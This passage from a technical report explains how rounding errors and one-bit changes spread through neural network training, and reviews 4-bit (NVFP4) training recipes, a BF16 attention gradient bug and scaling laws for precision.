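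After one pass over the training data (an epoch), the two networks classified 25.74% and 25.56% of the test images correctly. After two epochs the gap was 2.3 percentage points, and after three it was 10.4 points, with accuracies of 41.27% and 30.85%. By 500 epochs it had narrowed to about 0.1 points, with accuracies of 90.12% and 90.0%.

To see whether this pair was typical, Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks, each with a different weight changed by one bit. The standard deviation of their final accuracy was 0.21 percentage points, and on average two of these networks gave different answers on 10.6% of the test images. For 100 networks with entirely different starting weights, the figures were 0.23 points and 10.7%.

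The accuracies stay close because the differences mostly cancel. A 10.6% disagreement between two networks is 1,060 of 10,000 images. If a coin toss decided which network was right on each of these, their accuracies would typically differ by about √1,060 ≈ 33 images, or 0.33 points. The measured standard deviation of 0.21 points per network implies a typical difference of 0.30 points, close to this estimate.

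The effect also appeared in other networks. The table compares one-bit changes with runs in which every source of randomness varied.

| Network and data | Accuracy | Accuracy spread, one bit changed | Accuracy spread, all randomness | Different answers, one bit changed | Different answers, all randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST digits | 99.1% | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.30% | 0.56% |
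| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 0.13 | 0.18 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.21 | 0.26 | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 71.9% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Linear model, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.0% | 5.5% |

Only the linear model was almost unaffected by a one-bit change at any point in training. It has a single layer of weights, so its loss is convex. With one hidden layer added, one-bit changes altered 23.4% of the answers. In a small language model with a perplexity of about 75, they changed the most probable next word in 17.7% of cases.

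GPU libraries cause similar changes without anyone editing a weight, because their fastest routines do not always return the same bits. In one test, this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. When Summers and Dinneen varied only this, the trained networks' predictions differed on 10.5% of the test images. Switching to the repeatable routines made training about 15% slower.

Summers and Dinneen also tried to reduce the spread. Longer training, other learning rates, Adam and limits on the size of the gradient did not help. Averaging the predictions of five copies of the network, saved at different points in one training run, cut the disagreement from 10.7% to 6.1%, but the finished system needs more computation to run.

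### Why small differences grow: the edge of stability

The error recursion from earlier in the report suggests an explanation. Near a minimum, the loss in any one direction is approximately a parabola with curvature h. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies both the distance to the minimum and the difference between two runs by 1 − ηh, which plays the role of λ in the recursion.

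If ηh is between 0 and 2, the difference shrinks. If ηh is 2.1, the factor is −1.1, so the difference changes sign and grows by 10% at every step, going from 10^-10 to 0.01 in fewer than 200 steps. If ηh is exactly 2, the difference changes sign at every step but keeps its size. For example, gradient descent on the loss x² with a learning rate of 1, starting at x = 1, alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

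On a true parabola, training diverges when ηh is above 2. In 2021, researchers found that neural networks often train successfully in this range. The largest curvature of the loss, called its sharpness, rises during training until it slightly exceeds 2/η. It then hovers around that level while the loss keeps falling, though not at every step. This regime is called the edge of stability.

Sun, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Surprising Instabilities in Training Deep Networks and a Theoretical Analysis*, proposed that rounding errors grow in this regime because training is unstable, though only for short periods and in some of the weights. In their analysis of a one-layer network, the instability is strongest when a neuron's input is near the bend in its activation function. The weights oscillate more and more until they move away from the bend, into a region with lower curvature. The data can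 later push them back, which restarts the cycle. The loss does not diverge, but a tiny difference between two runs grows with each cycle.

In a test on a one-layer network trained on a single image, training was smooth when the learning rate η was below 0.03. The sharpness stayed below 2/η, and rounding differences did not grow. Between 0.03 and 0.1, the loss oscillated, the sharpness repeatedly exceeded 2/η, and the rounding differences grew quickly and then levelled off. Above 0.1, the loss diverged.

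Sun and colleagues introduced a rounding error into the training of a real network, ResNet-56, by changing how they computed the weight update. Each update subtracts η × g from the weights, where g is the gradient or its moving average. They computed η × g as (η/k) × (k × g), which is the same number in exact arithmetic. If k is 3, the division and the multiplication both round, so the last bit of the update can change. If k is a power of two, both operations change only the exponent, so there is no rounding and the run should not change.

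The results matched this prediction. With all random choices fixed, k = 1, 2, 4 and 8 gave a final accuracy of 93.47%, k = 3, 6 and 12 gave 93.29%, and k = 5 and 10 gave 93.40%. Sun and colleagues ran every setting three times and got the same accuracy each time, apart from one entry of 94.47% that looks like a misprint. The differences between k = 1, 3 and 5 therefore came only from rounding.

Across six values of k, the standard deviation of the final accuracy was 0.16 points on average. It was 0.17 points across six random orders of the training images, although a different order disturbs the gradient about 200 million times more than the change in the last bit does. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function gave a similar spread, so the jump in ReLU's slope is not the cause. The effect also remained with 64-bit arithmetic.

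The differences stopped growing when the learning rate was low enough. They died out at 0.000003, for example, but that is about 32,000 times lower than the usual 0.1, so it is not a practical remedy. The effect of the learning rate fits the edge-of-stability explanation, but the sharpness measurements come from much smaller networks. Another possible cause is negative curvature, where the loss curves downwards. If the curvature h is negative, 1 − ηh is above 1 at any learning rate η, so two runs move apart even far from the edge of stability.

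### When in training a change matters

Rounding happens at every step, so it is useful to know when training is most sensitive to it. To measure this, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to a chosen moment, made two copies, and slightly changed the weights of one. They then trained both copies with the same images in the same order, using deterministic arithmetic. Without the change, the two copies stayed identical.

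They compared the finished copies by their loss barrier, which measures how far the loss rises on the straight line between two sets of weights. If θ and θ′ are the final weights and ℓ is the training loss, then

barrier = largest value of ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)

for α between 0 and 1. Take the loss (ab − 1)² again. Between the solutions (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), the loss rises to only 0.016, so the barrier is small. Between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the line passes through (0, 0), where the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1.

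A high barrier means that training ended in separate valleys of the loss, but the networks may still behave the same way. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the product 1. In a real network, swapping two neurons in the same layer also changes the weights without changing the output. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered the neurons of one copy to match the other as closely as possible. This did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions.

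Their main experiment trained the image classifier ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Changing the weights at the start of training by 0.01% of their typical size led to a high barrier, and so did changing a single weight. The same change made after about 125 of the 25,000 training steps (0.5%) had much less effect. Halfway through, only changes as large as 10% of the initial weights produced a barrier. Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start and using a wider network with fewer layers both made training less sensitive, but even together they did not remove the barriers.

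Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let the random choices differ. The final accuracies varied almost as much as when the choices differed from the start. This seems to conflict with Kwok and colleagues' result, but they made a single change, while Summers and Dinneen's random choices kept disturbing training for the remaining 450 epochs. Two networks in the same valley can also give different answers to individual inputs. Rounding errors occur throughout training, so in this respect they are more like Summers and Dinneen's random choices than a single late change.

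Pre-trained image models were much less sensitive. Kwok and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 classes, then continued training it on CIFAR-10. Changes of up to 1% of the initial weight scale produced barriers of 0.00. The weights still moved apart, but the final distance between them hardly depended on the size of the change. It was 39.4 after a change of 0.001% and 40.4 after a change of 1%.

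Language models did not follow the same pattern. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of BERT, saved at different points in pre-training, the version with the most pre-training had the highest barriers on two of the five tasks. Longer pre-training also made OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, more sensitive in some cases when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. They suggest that long pre-training may make a model more brittle, but they did not test this.

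### Exponential growth that stops early

Kwok and colleagues checked whether the distance between the weights of the two ResNet-20 copies grew exponentially, as in the expanding case of the error recursion. They did not find exponential growth over all of training, but other researchers did find exponential growth.

The usual measure is the Lyapunov exponent, the average growth rate of a small difference. For a distance d(0) at the start and d(τ) after τ steps, it is

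Λ = (1/τ) · ln(d(τ)/d(0))

Small differences grow exponentially when the exponent is positive and shrink when it is negative. In the error recursion, the exponent would be ln λ, so the median growth factor of 1.35 in Jones's chaotic text-generation loops corresponds to an exponent of 0.30.

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, measured the exponent for a small network with one hidden layer and about 50,000 weights, trained to recognize handwritten digits. They computed each gradient from all the training images, so training had no randomness and each epoch was one step. They then changed every starting weight by up to 10^-8 and tracked the distance between the runs.

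At low learning rates, the distance did not grow exponentially. The exponent turned positive at learning rates between about 1 and 10. At a rate of 10 it averaged 0.68, so the distance almost doubled at every step. This lasted for about 30 steps, enough to multiply a difference by roughly 700 million, and then the distance levelled off. A follow-up, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), reduced all the weights at each step to a single number and still recovered the exponent and the time at which the growth stops.

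The network learned fastest in the same range. It needed the fewest steps to reach 90% accuracy at a learning rate of about 7.5, where nearly all starting points showed exponential growth. At a rate of 20, it didn't learn anything useful.

These results are compatible with those of Kwok and colleagues if the exponential phase is short. A difference that doubles at every step can reach its full size within a few dozen steps. On a plot of 25,000 steps, that phase would be almost invisible, and only the slow drift after it would show. Such fast growth would also explain why the size of the original change hardly affects the final distance, since a change a thousand times smaller needs only about ten more doublings to reach the same size. However, the two sets of experiments used different networks, learning rates and training methods, and no one has yet run both measurements on the same network.

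### Why more precise starting weights did not help

If a smaller difference only takes a little longer to grow, making the starting weights more precise should not make the trained network more reproducible. Ly and Gong (2025) tested this in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* by training pairs of networks whose starting weights differed by at most ε and measuring the share of inputs on which the trained networks gave different answers. They used a processor that repeats its calculations exactly, so that only the starting weights differed.

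They summarized the result with an exponent φ, defined by

share of different answers ∝ ε^φ

If φ is 1, making the starting weights ten times more precise cuts the disagreement to a tenth, while if φ is 0, it makes no difference. φ was 0.00 ± 0.01 for a 12-layer network with about 12,000 weights, trained on handwritten digits with half of the training labels deliberately wrong. The networks disagreed on about 2.9% of inputs however small ε was. Their average accuracy was 97.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

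Ly and Gong explain this with riddled basins. A basin is the set of starting weights that lead to the same outcome, and in a riddled basin every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different outcome. In their 12-layer network, groups of neurons shrank to zero during training, and which neurons vanished depended on the starting weights. A grid of starting points led to 1,772 different combinations of vanished neurons. When two starting points differed only in the last bit of one weight, they led to different combinations about 48% of the time.

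This goes beyond ordinary chaos, where the exact path is unpredictable but the final outcome may still be predictable. Ly and Gong showed that the known conditions for riddled basins hold in a network with only four weights. Even there, φ was 0.08 rather than zero, so halving the share of unpredictable outcomes requires setting the starting weights almost 10,000 times more precisely.

For larger networks the evidence is less direct. The level of disagreement stays constant while ε shrinks ten billion times, which could result from either riddled basins or fast exponential growth. Differences that double at every step grow ten billion times in about 33 steps, and these networks trained for thousands. Under either explanation, more precise starting weights don't help. Ly and Gong found similar behaviour in other networks, including BERT. In most of the settings they tried, a lower learning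 rate made training reproducible but worsened the results.

### What stays predictable

The only way to predict the exact final weights is to repeat the run bit for bit. Repeated runs give identical results if the hardware, the software and the order of every addition stay the same, as Sun and colleagues found. Anything that changes the rounding, such as a different number format or a different number of GPUs, can change the weights.

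A useful bound on the difference between two training runs is also out of reach for now. Such a bound would normally tighten as rounding errors shrink, but in these experiments the final difference barely depended on the size of the initial difference. A guarantee that both runs end in the same valley is a more realistic goal late in training or in a pre-trained image model, though no one has proved one.

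In Summers and Dinneen's tests on image classifiers of ordinary size, the standard deviation of accuracy was at most about a quarter of a percentage point, whether they changed one bit or all the random choices. However, in Ly and Gong's grid, some starting points led all the weights towards zero, and those networks did no better than guessing.

With a standard deviation of 0.21 points, two single runs typically differ by 0.3 points even if their number formats are equally good. Showing that one format is better by 0.1 points would take about 35 runs of each. Few researchers can afford that for a large model, so the spread in 4-bit training, covered in the next section, is an important part of the evidence.

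Most of these results come from small image classifiers. The largest language model studied has about a billion weights, and Kwok and colleagues only fine-tuned it, averaging results over two runs. None of the studies trained a large language model from random weights twice with a one-bit difference, or measured such a model's Lyapunov exponent. Wider networks were more consistent in Summers and Dinneen's tests. One-bit changes altered 38% of the answers of a ResNet-14 with an eighth of the usual width, but only 3.8% at eight times the usual width. Larger language models might also be more consistent, but the BERT and OLMo results are a reason not to assume so.

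## What long training runs at 8 and 4 bits show

Training a large language model a hundred times, as Summers and Dinneen did with small image classifiers, would cost too much, so the evidence at that scale comes from a few long runs, which developers compare mainly by their loss gaps. An NVFP4 number has only one fraction bit, yet the best of these runs finish with a loss about 1% above that of BF16. The recipes work because they control bias in the backward pass much more strictly than random error.

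### Why random errors average out and bias does not

A training step averages the gradient over every token in the batch. Suppose rounding gives each token's gradient an error with bias b and a random part of typical size σ, independent from token to token. Over N tokens, the error of the average is about

b ± σ/√N

For example, a gradient entry might be 0.3 for every token, in a format whose nearest representable values are 0 and 1. Round-to-nearest returns 0 every time, so the average is 0 however large the batch is. Stochastic rounding returns 1 for about 30% of the tokens. Its average has a typical error of 0.005 over 10,000 tokens and 0.0002 over a large batch of 6 million.

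Real gradients vary between tokens, so round-to-nearest errors also partly cancel. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* attributes the remaining bias to small values that round to zero, large values that hit the format's maximum, and digits that fall more often on one side of a rounding boundary.

The forward pass has no comparable averaging, because each token's prediction depends on that token's own rounded numbers.

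### The parts of a 4-bit recipe

**Block scales.** NVFP4 scales each block so that its largest number becomes 6. The next value down is 4, so the block cannot represent anything between 67% and 100% of its largest number. A number at 75% of the maximum becomes 4.5 and rounds to 4, which is 11% too small. If the largest number maps to 4 instead, the number at 75% becomes exactly 3, but the smallest numbers in the block lose some accuracy. Four Over Six, a 2025 technique, tries both scales for each block and keeps the one with the smaller error.

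In *Quartet II* (2026), Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues measured the effect of Four Over Six on normally distributed random numbers. It lowered the average squared error from 0.0090 to 0.0076. It did not change the error of 0.0124 for the 16-by-16 tiles that NVIDIA uses for weights, because 256 numbers share one scale in each tile.

**Random Hadamard transforms.** One very large number in a block can make the others round to 0. In a block with one 8 and fifteen copies of 0.3, the scale is 8/6 = 1.33. Because 0.3 is less than a quarter of that, all fifteen small numbers round to 0.

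A Hadamard transform spreads the large number over the whole block before rounding. It multiplies the block by a matrix whose entries are all +1/4 or −1/4, arranged so that the rows are perpendicular. The sixteen numbers become one 3.125 and fifteen copies of 1.925, which NVFP4 rounds to 3.125 and 2.083 (ignoring the rounding of the scale itself). Reversing the transform gives 8.59 and fifteen copies of 0.26. The large number is now 7% too high, but the small ones are no longer rounded to zero, and the total squared error falls from 1.35 to 0.38.

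The program never has to reverse the transform. It applies the same matrix H to both factors of a matrix product, and H cancels:

(AH)(HᵀB) = AB

It also flips the signs of randomly chosen positions first, because some regular patterns would otherwise create an outlier. For example, sixteen ones would become one 4 and fifteen zeros.

NVIDIA transforms only the two inputs of the product that gives the weight gradient. Transforming the weights too would make them round differently in the forward and backward passes, which the 16-by-16 tiles are meant to prevent.

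NVIDIA rounds gradients stochastically, which keeps them unbiased. When it rounded the weights or layer inputs of a 1.2-billion-weight model this way, training diverged, probably because stochastic rounding has larger errors than round-to-nearest. Panferov and colleagues measured an average squared error of 0.0235 for stochastic rounding, about 2.6 times that of round-to-nearest.

Their alternative, MS-EDEN, is almost as accurate as round-to-nearest (0.0094) and still unbiased to a very good approximation. It applies a random Hadamard transform to 128 numbers at a time, rounds them to the nearest NVFP4 values, and then rescales each block. Suppose a block holds just two numbers, x = (1, 0.4), which round to (1, 0.5). The correction factor is

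S = (1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4) / (1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 1.16/1.2 = 0.967

and the corrected block is (0.967, 0.483). The remaining error, (−0.033, +0.083), is perpendicular to x. The block therefore has exactly the right length in the direction of x, and only sideways error is left. The random transform points that sideways error in a different direction each time, so it averages out.

In practice S lies between 0.94 and 1.06, but neighbouring FP8 scales differ by at least 6%. MS-EDEN therefore rounds the corrected scale stochastically. This adds little error, since FP8 is much finer than the 4-bit format used for the elements.

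To test for bias, Panferov and colleagues ran the backward pass of a pre-trained model with about a billion weights many times on the same data, with new random numbers each time, and averaged the gradients. If a method is unbiased, the squared error of the average falls in inverse proportion to the number of runs. It did so for MS-EDEN and NVIDIA's recipe, but levelled off when they added Four Over Six to the backward pass. Four Over Six picks whichever of two scales gives the smaller error, and this choice introduces bias even though stochastic rounding is unbiased at either scale.

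They then trained a 1.9-billion-weight model on 38 billion tokens with every linear layer in NVFP4. Its validation loss was 1.44% above BF16, compared with 1.92% for NVIDIA's method. The uncertainty, estimated from three repeats, was about 0.02 percentage points, so the improvement is real at this scale.

**High-precision layers.** NVIDIA found that 4-bit precision causes the most trouble in the last layers. In the 1.2-billion-weight model, keeping the last four blocks in BF16 made training stable, but keeping the first four in BF16 did not. The weight gradients in the last layers also had larger rounding errors. Even NVIDIA's FP8 training keeps the first block and the last two in BF16.

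### NVIDIA's 10-trillion-token run

NVIDIA combined these parts, with stochastic rounding for the gradients, to train a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens in about 1.7 million optimizer steps. The baseline was the same model trained in FP8, so the comparison does not show how the result differs from BF16 training.

The loss gap stayed below 1% while the learning rate was constant. It grew to slightly more than 1.5% when the learning rate fell over the last 20% of training. Benchmark scores were mixed:

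| Benchmark | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 59.11 | 55.91 |

The MMLU-Pro scores match within 0.04 points partly by luck. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, trained two other models three times each with this recipe, and the MMLU-Pro scores of identical runs differed by about 3 points. The lower coding scores could also be chance, and NVIDIA suspects noisy evaluations. The loss is a much more precise measure, and it shows a small but real degradation from 4-bit training.

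Most of that gap in loss seems to come from the 4-bit forward pass, which represents the current weights and inputs too coarsely, rather than from errors that built up over 1.7 million steps. When NVIDIA switched to BF16 at 8.2 trillion tokens, the loss matched the FP8 baseline. Switching only the forward pass cut the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, while switching only the backward pass did not help. Even a switch in the last 1% of training removed much of the gap, which would be unlikely if rounding had steadily pushed the weights to a worse place. Switching only the forward pass for the last 18% of training also takes little extra compute, as it puts only about 6% of all computation in high precision.

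Closing a loss gap of one percentage point can take many more training tokens. In a separate test that trained an 8-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens, the loss gap to BF16 was about 1.5% for NVFP4 and 2.5% for MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as NVFP4.

### Competing recipes over a trillion tokens

Agrusa and colleagues compared recipes on two models, using the same software and type of GPU. One model has 8 billion weights and uses all of them for every token. The other is a mixture-of-experts model with about 32 billion weights. It sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so it uses about 3 billion weights per token.

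Starting from NVIDIA's recipe, they made four changes, one after another:

1. Every 16 weights get their own scale, instead of sharing one across a 16-by-16 tile. The backward pass takes the already rounded weights and rounds them again in the other direction, which keeps the two versions close.
2. Both matrix products of the backward pass use Hadamard transforms over 128 numbers, with new random signs throughout training.
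3. MS-EDEN replaces stochastic rounding for the gradients, and Four Over Six chooses the scales for the other numbers in the backward pass.
4. Four Over Six also chooses the scales in the forward pass.

Each change lowered the loss in the mixture-of-experts model, and the third helped most. They named the resulting method Mosaic NVFP4 and used it to train both models for a trillion tokens, keeping the last 15% of layers in BF16.

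| | 8 billion weights | 32 billion weights, 3 billion used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Final training loss gap to BF16, Mosaic | below 1.2% | below 0.81% |
| Improvement over NVIDIA's recipe | 0.24 percentage points | 0.36 percentage points |
| Largest loss difference between three identical runs | 0.027% | 0.06% |

The improvements are six to nine times as large as the differences between identical runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, although three runs may understate the true spread. They barely showed up on benchmarks. Agrusa and colleagues compared six groups of tasks per model, and only 2 of the 12 differences, both in Mosaic's favour, were larger than the spread between repeats.

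Some bias was also harmless in this recipe. Four Over Six was biased in the backward pass in the averaging test, but using it there for the weights and inputs, with MS-EDEN for the gradients, did not hurt. With every layer quantized, this combination had the lowest loss of the four variants tried, though by a small margin. Using MS-EDEN for all the backward numbers was no better. When the last layers stayed in BF16, the four variants were indistinguishable.

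Training with every linear layer in NVFP4, instead of keeping some in higher precision, was a much bigger problem. The 8-billion-weight model trained normally for 300 billion tokens (about 48,000 steps) and then diverged. Agrusa and colleagues suspect that 4 bits cannot represent some layers well enough, because the other model's loss gap also kept growing when every layer was in NVFP4, whichever backward method they used.

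### What this means for short tests

The ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Before that, weaker recipes often had lower losses than the strongest ones. Agrusa and colleagues suggest random signs, ordinary training noise and different speeds of convergence as possible reasons. They conclude that short tests can detect a catastrophic failure but cannot show which recipe will end with the lowest loss.

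Even a catastrophic failure can happen too late in training for a short test to catch it. Panferov and colleagues' fully 4-bit model was stable for 38 billion tokens, and *FP4 All the Way* (2025) describes training with mostly 4-bit numbers on up to 200 billion tokens. Both runs stopped before the point where the 8-billion-weight model diverged, so they do not show that a larger model could have continued safely without high-precision layers.

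Results from small models can also be misleading. In NVIDIA's 1.2-billion-weight model, the size of the Hadamard matrix and the random signs made almost no difference. In the 12-billion-weight model, 4-by-4 matrices gave a higher loss than 16-by-16 ones, and leaving out the random signs also made results worse. A test that ends before the learning rate falls also misses the phase in which the loss gap grows.

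Starting from a late checkpoint takes less compute than a full run and still tests the sensitive late phase of training. NVIDIA did this with the 12-billion-weight model, removing one part of the recipe at a time after 3.43 trillion tokens. The loss got worse each time, although training stayed stable with only the last four blocks in BF16. Because every variant starts from weights that the full recipe produced, such a test cannot show whether a variant would have reached that point if used from the start.

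### 4 bits from pretraining to reinforcement learning

The largest of these 4-bit runs trained Inkling 2 Small, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion of its 594 billion weights per token, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Only the forward pass of the expert layers used 4-bit numbers. The company kept the same number formats from the start of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores.

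Thinking Machines Lab chose the formats by weighing error, bias and speed at each stage. Pretraining processes trillions of tokens, and each attempt in reinforcement learning can generate tens of thousands, so a faster forward pass saves the most time there. Weights with fewer bits also speed up generation because the GPU loads them from memory for every token. The backward pass, where bias matters more, uses MXFP8. Training with 4-bit weights throughout also lets the developers release a 4-bit version without a separate calibration step.

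In the company's largest jobs, this recipe was 8% faster in pretraining and 20% faster in reinforcement learning than using MXFP8 throughout. These gains are much smaller than NVFP4's threefold advantage in peak speed, presumably because only part of the work runs in 4 bits. Reinforcement learning may have gained more because it includes generating text, which involves only forward passes.

Inkling 2 Small solved 72.1% of the tasks in the coding benchmark DeepSWE v1.1, the second-best result among the five models the company compared. A model with a 4-bit forward pass can therefore be competitive, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of 4-bit arithmetic on accuracy, because the models differ in much more than their number formats.

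A smaller model followed two weeks later. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a 26.4-billion-weight model that runs its middle layers three times for every token. The lab trained most of the model's weights in NVFP4 but used MXFP8 for the last four layers, which fits the evidence that the last layers need more precision.

LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in BF16 and in five setups that used MXFP8 or NVFP4. The reward curves of all six overlapped closely, and the low-precision setups generated answers faster than BF16. This rules out a large loss of quality, but a difference the size of the one between the pretraining recipes could easily be too small to see in the curves.

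### A BF16 error that appeared halfway through training

Training can also fail late at 16 bits. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, trained a 450-million-weight model on 50 billion tokens with FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention routine. Training looked healthy for 25 billion tokens. Then the size of the gradient grew about a thousandfold, and the final loss was 1.87, compared with 1.67 for the same model with FP32 attention. The program never produced an infinite or "not a number" value, so nothing signalled an error.

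The cause is a sum that should be exactly zero. For each token, attention compares a list of numbers called the query with a key for each earlier token, which gives one score per key, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the gradients of the scores, g₁ to gₙ, always add up to zero. The gradient of the query is

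α · (g₁k₁ + g₂k₂ + … + gₙkₙ)

where k₁ to kₙ are the keys and α is a fixed scaling factor. If all the keys share a common part, it is multiplied by the sum of the g's and disappears. FlashAttention-3 rounds the g's to BF16 before this multiplication. The rounded values no longer add up to exactly zero, so some of the common part leaks into the gradient.

One of Chen and colleagues' examples has four keys whose first number is 65,536, with α = 1/8. The exact score gradients are

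1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0

which add up to zero, so the first number of the query gradient should be 0. BF16 cannot represent 1 + 3/1024 and rounds it to 1. The sum is now −3/1024, and the first number becomes −3/1024 × 65,536 / 8 = −24. The relative rounding error is only 0.3%, but the result is entirely wrong. The convergence theorems discussed earlier do not cover this kind of cancellation.

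The leak matters most late in training, when keys can become large and attention can concentrate on a single key. The true gradient is then close to zero, so even a small leak exceeds it. The wrong gradient pushes the scores higher, and the keys and the leak grow with them, as in the expanding case of the error recursion.

To confirm that rounding was the cause, Chen and colleagues froze the model after 33.6 billion tokens and recomputed the backward pass of only two attention layers in FP32. Every forward result was bit-for-bit identical, but the typical size of the whole model's gradient fell from 5,354 to 18.

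Part of the error came from the forward pass, where FlashAttention-3 scales the scores and subtracts the largest one in a single rounded operation, so the largest score does not become exactly zero. This distorts the output, which the backward pass reuses. Subtracting before scaling fixes that problem but not the broken sum.

Chen and colleagues propose a repair, GProj, that makes the rounded g's add up to zero again. It sums them and subtracts the total, spread over the keys in proportion to their rounded probabilities. In the example, each key has a probability of 1/4, so GProj adds 3/4096 to each of the four values. They then add up to zero, and the first number of the query gradient is exactly 0.

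Five versions of the model trained on the same data in the same order:

| Attention method | Typical error of the query gradient | Typical score size in layer 11 after 33.6 billion tokens | Gradient size first exceeded 10 | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 | 773% | 51,057 | at 29.9 billion tokens | 1.866 |
| Average key subtracted first | – | 17,272 | at 33.2 billion tokens | 1.903 |
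| Forward pass repaired | 219% | 49,158 | never | 1.679 |
| GProj | 0.34% | 7 | never | 1.665 |
| FP32 attention | 0.38% | 7 | never | 1.665 |

The errors come from eight sets of attention inputs that Chen and colleagues saved from the failing run. Subtracting the average key shrinks the common part but only delayed the failure, by about 3 billion tokens. When attention concentrates on one key, the leak is proportional to that key, so subtracting the average of all the keys does not remove it.

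The run with the repaired forward pass had a stable loss curve, even though the errors in its query gradients were more than twice as large as the gradients themselves and its layer 11 scores were thousands of times too large. A stable loss curve is therefore not evidence that the gradients are correct. GProj made each training step 4.7% slower, while an optimized FP32 version made it 33% slower.

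On the saved inputs, NVIDIA's cuDNN library and PyTorch's fast attention routines gave query gradients about as inaccurate as those from FlashAttention-3 with its forward pass fixed.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. The five runs used one small model with an unusual design and one random seed. They also did not normalize queries and keys, which is a common way to keep scores from growing. When Chen and colleagues trained three standard transformers with 102 million weights, switching the attention backward pass to FP32 changed the gradient by less than 1% at the normal learning rate and by up to 12% at four times that rate.

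The result still matters for the 4-bit comparisons, because they use BF16 as the reference for loss. The run with the repaired forward pass ended with a loss 0.8% higher than the run with FP32 attention, a difference about as large as the gap between Mosaic and BF16 in the mixture-of-experts model. If a BF16 baseline has an undetected error of that size, a 4-bit run that matches its loss is also too high by the same amount.

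## Formulas that predict the loss from the number of bits

To rank 4-bit recipes in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa and colleagues used runs of a trillion tokens, which few developers can afford. A cheaper approach is to train many small models, fit a formula to their final losses, and use it to estimate the loss of a large model. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law. The standard one, Chinchilla, gives the loss L of a model with N weights trained on D tokens as

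L = A · N^(−α) + B · D^(−β) + E

A, B, E, α and β are positive constants fitted to the runs. The first term shrinks as the model grows, the second shrinks with more data, and E always remains. If α is 0.5, for example, quadrupling the number of weights halves the first term.

### Low precision as a smaller model

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits to this formula. They proposed that a low-precision model performs like a smaller model in high precision, and replaced N with an effective number of parameters:

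N_eff = N · (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

Here P is the number of bits and γ is another fitted constant. The cube stands for three factors, one each for the weights, the layer inputs and the cached attention values. In the actual fit, each factor has its own γ and an offset in the exponent. All three approach 1 as P grows, so each extra bit helps less than the one before.

The fit used 465 training runs of models with 30 to 220 million weights, trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens at 3 to 16 bits. The low-precision runs used integer formats, whose values are evenly spaced, and rounded numbers only in the forward pass.

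For a model with 430 million weights trained on 12.8 billion tokens, the published constants give BF16 terms of 0.222, 0.173 and 2.765, which add up to a predicted loss of 3.160. At 8 bits, the factors are 0.93 for the weights, 0.89 for the layer inputs and almost 1 for the attention cache. The model then performs like one with 356 million weights, and its predicted loss is 3.182, 0.7% higher than with BF16. At 4 bits, the factors fall to 0.70, 0.33 and 0.83, which leaves 82 million effective weights and raises the predicted loss to 3.44, 9% above BF16.

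When Kumar and colleagues compared several formulas on runs they had left out of the fit, this one explained 82% of the variation in loss. A formula that also shrank the effective amount of data explained 84% but needed an extra constant. They then trained models with up to 1.7 billion weights in floating-point formats. The measured losses followed the predicted trend but were slightly lower, and the gap became more visible at 4 bits.

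The formula can also help choose a precision. If the compute used for training is proportional to N · D · P, the best precision is 7 to 8 bits for any amount of compute. If the model size is fixed in advance, the best precision rises with the logarithm of the compute.

### How extra training data can hurt a rounded model

Many developers train in BF16 and round the weights only once, at the end. Kumar and colleagues found that this adds a loss of about

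δ = C · (D^0.51 / N^0.34) · e^(−P/0.59)

Doubling the training data therefore raises the added loss by 42%, doubling the number of weights lowers it by 21%, and removing one bit multiplies it by 5.4. The formula explained 97% of the variation in the added loss. Kumar and colleagues saw the same pattern with three rounding methods, including plain round-to-nearest.

As training data increases, the loss before rounding falls more and more slowly, while the loss added by rounding keeps growing. Beyond some amount of data, further training makes the rounded model worse. Each bit removed divides that amount by about 5.4. At 8 bits, the amount is too large for the effect to matter. In models trained on well over 1,000 tokens per weight, the effect becomes noticeable at around 5 bits and dominates below that. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight, so such ratios are realistic.

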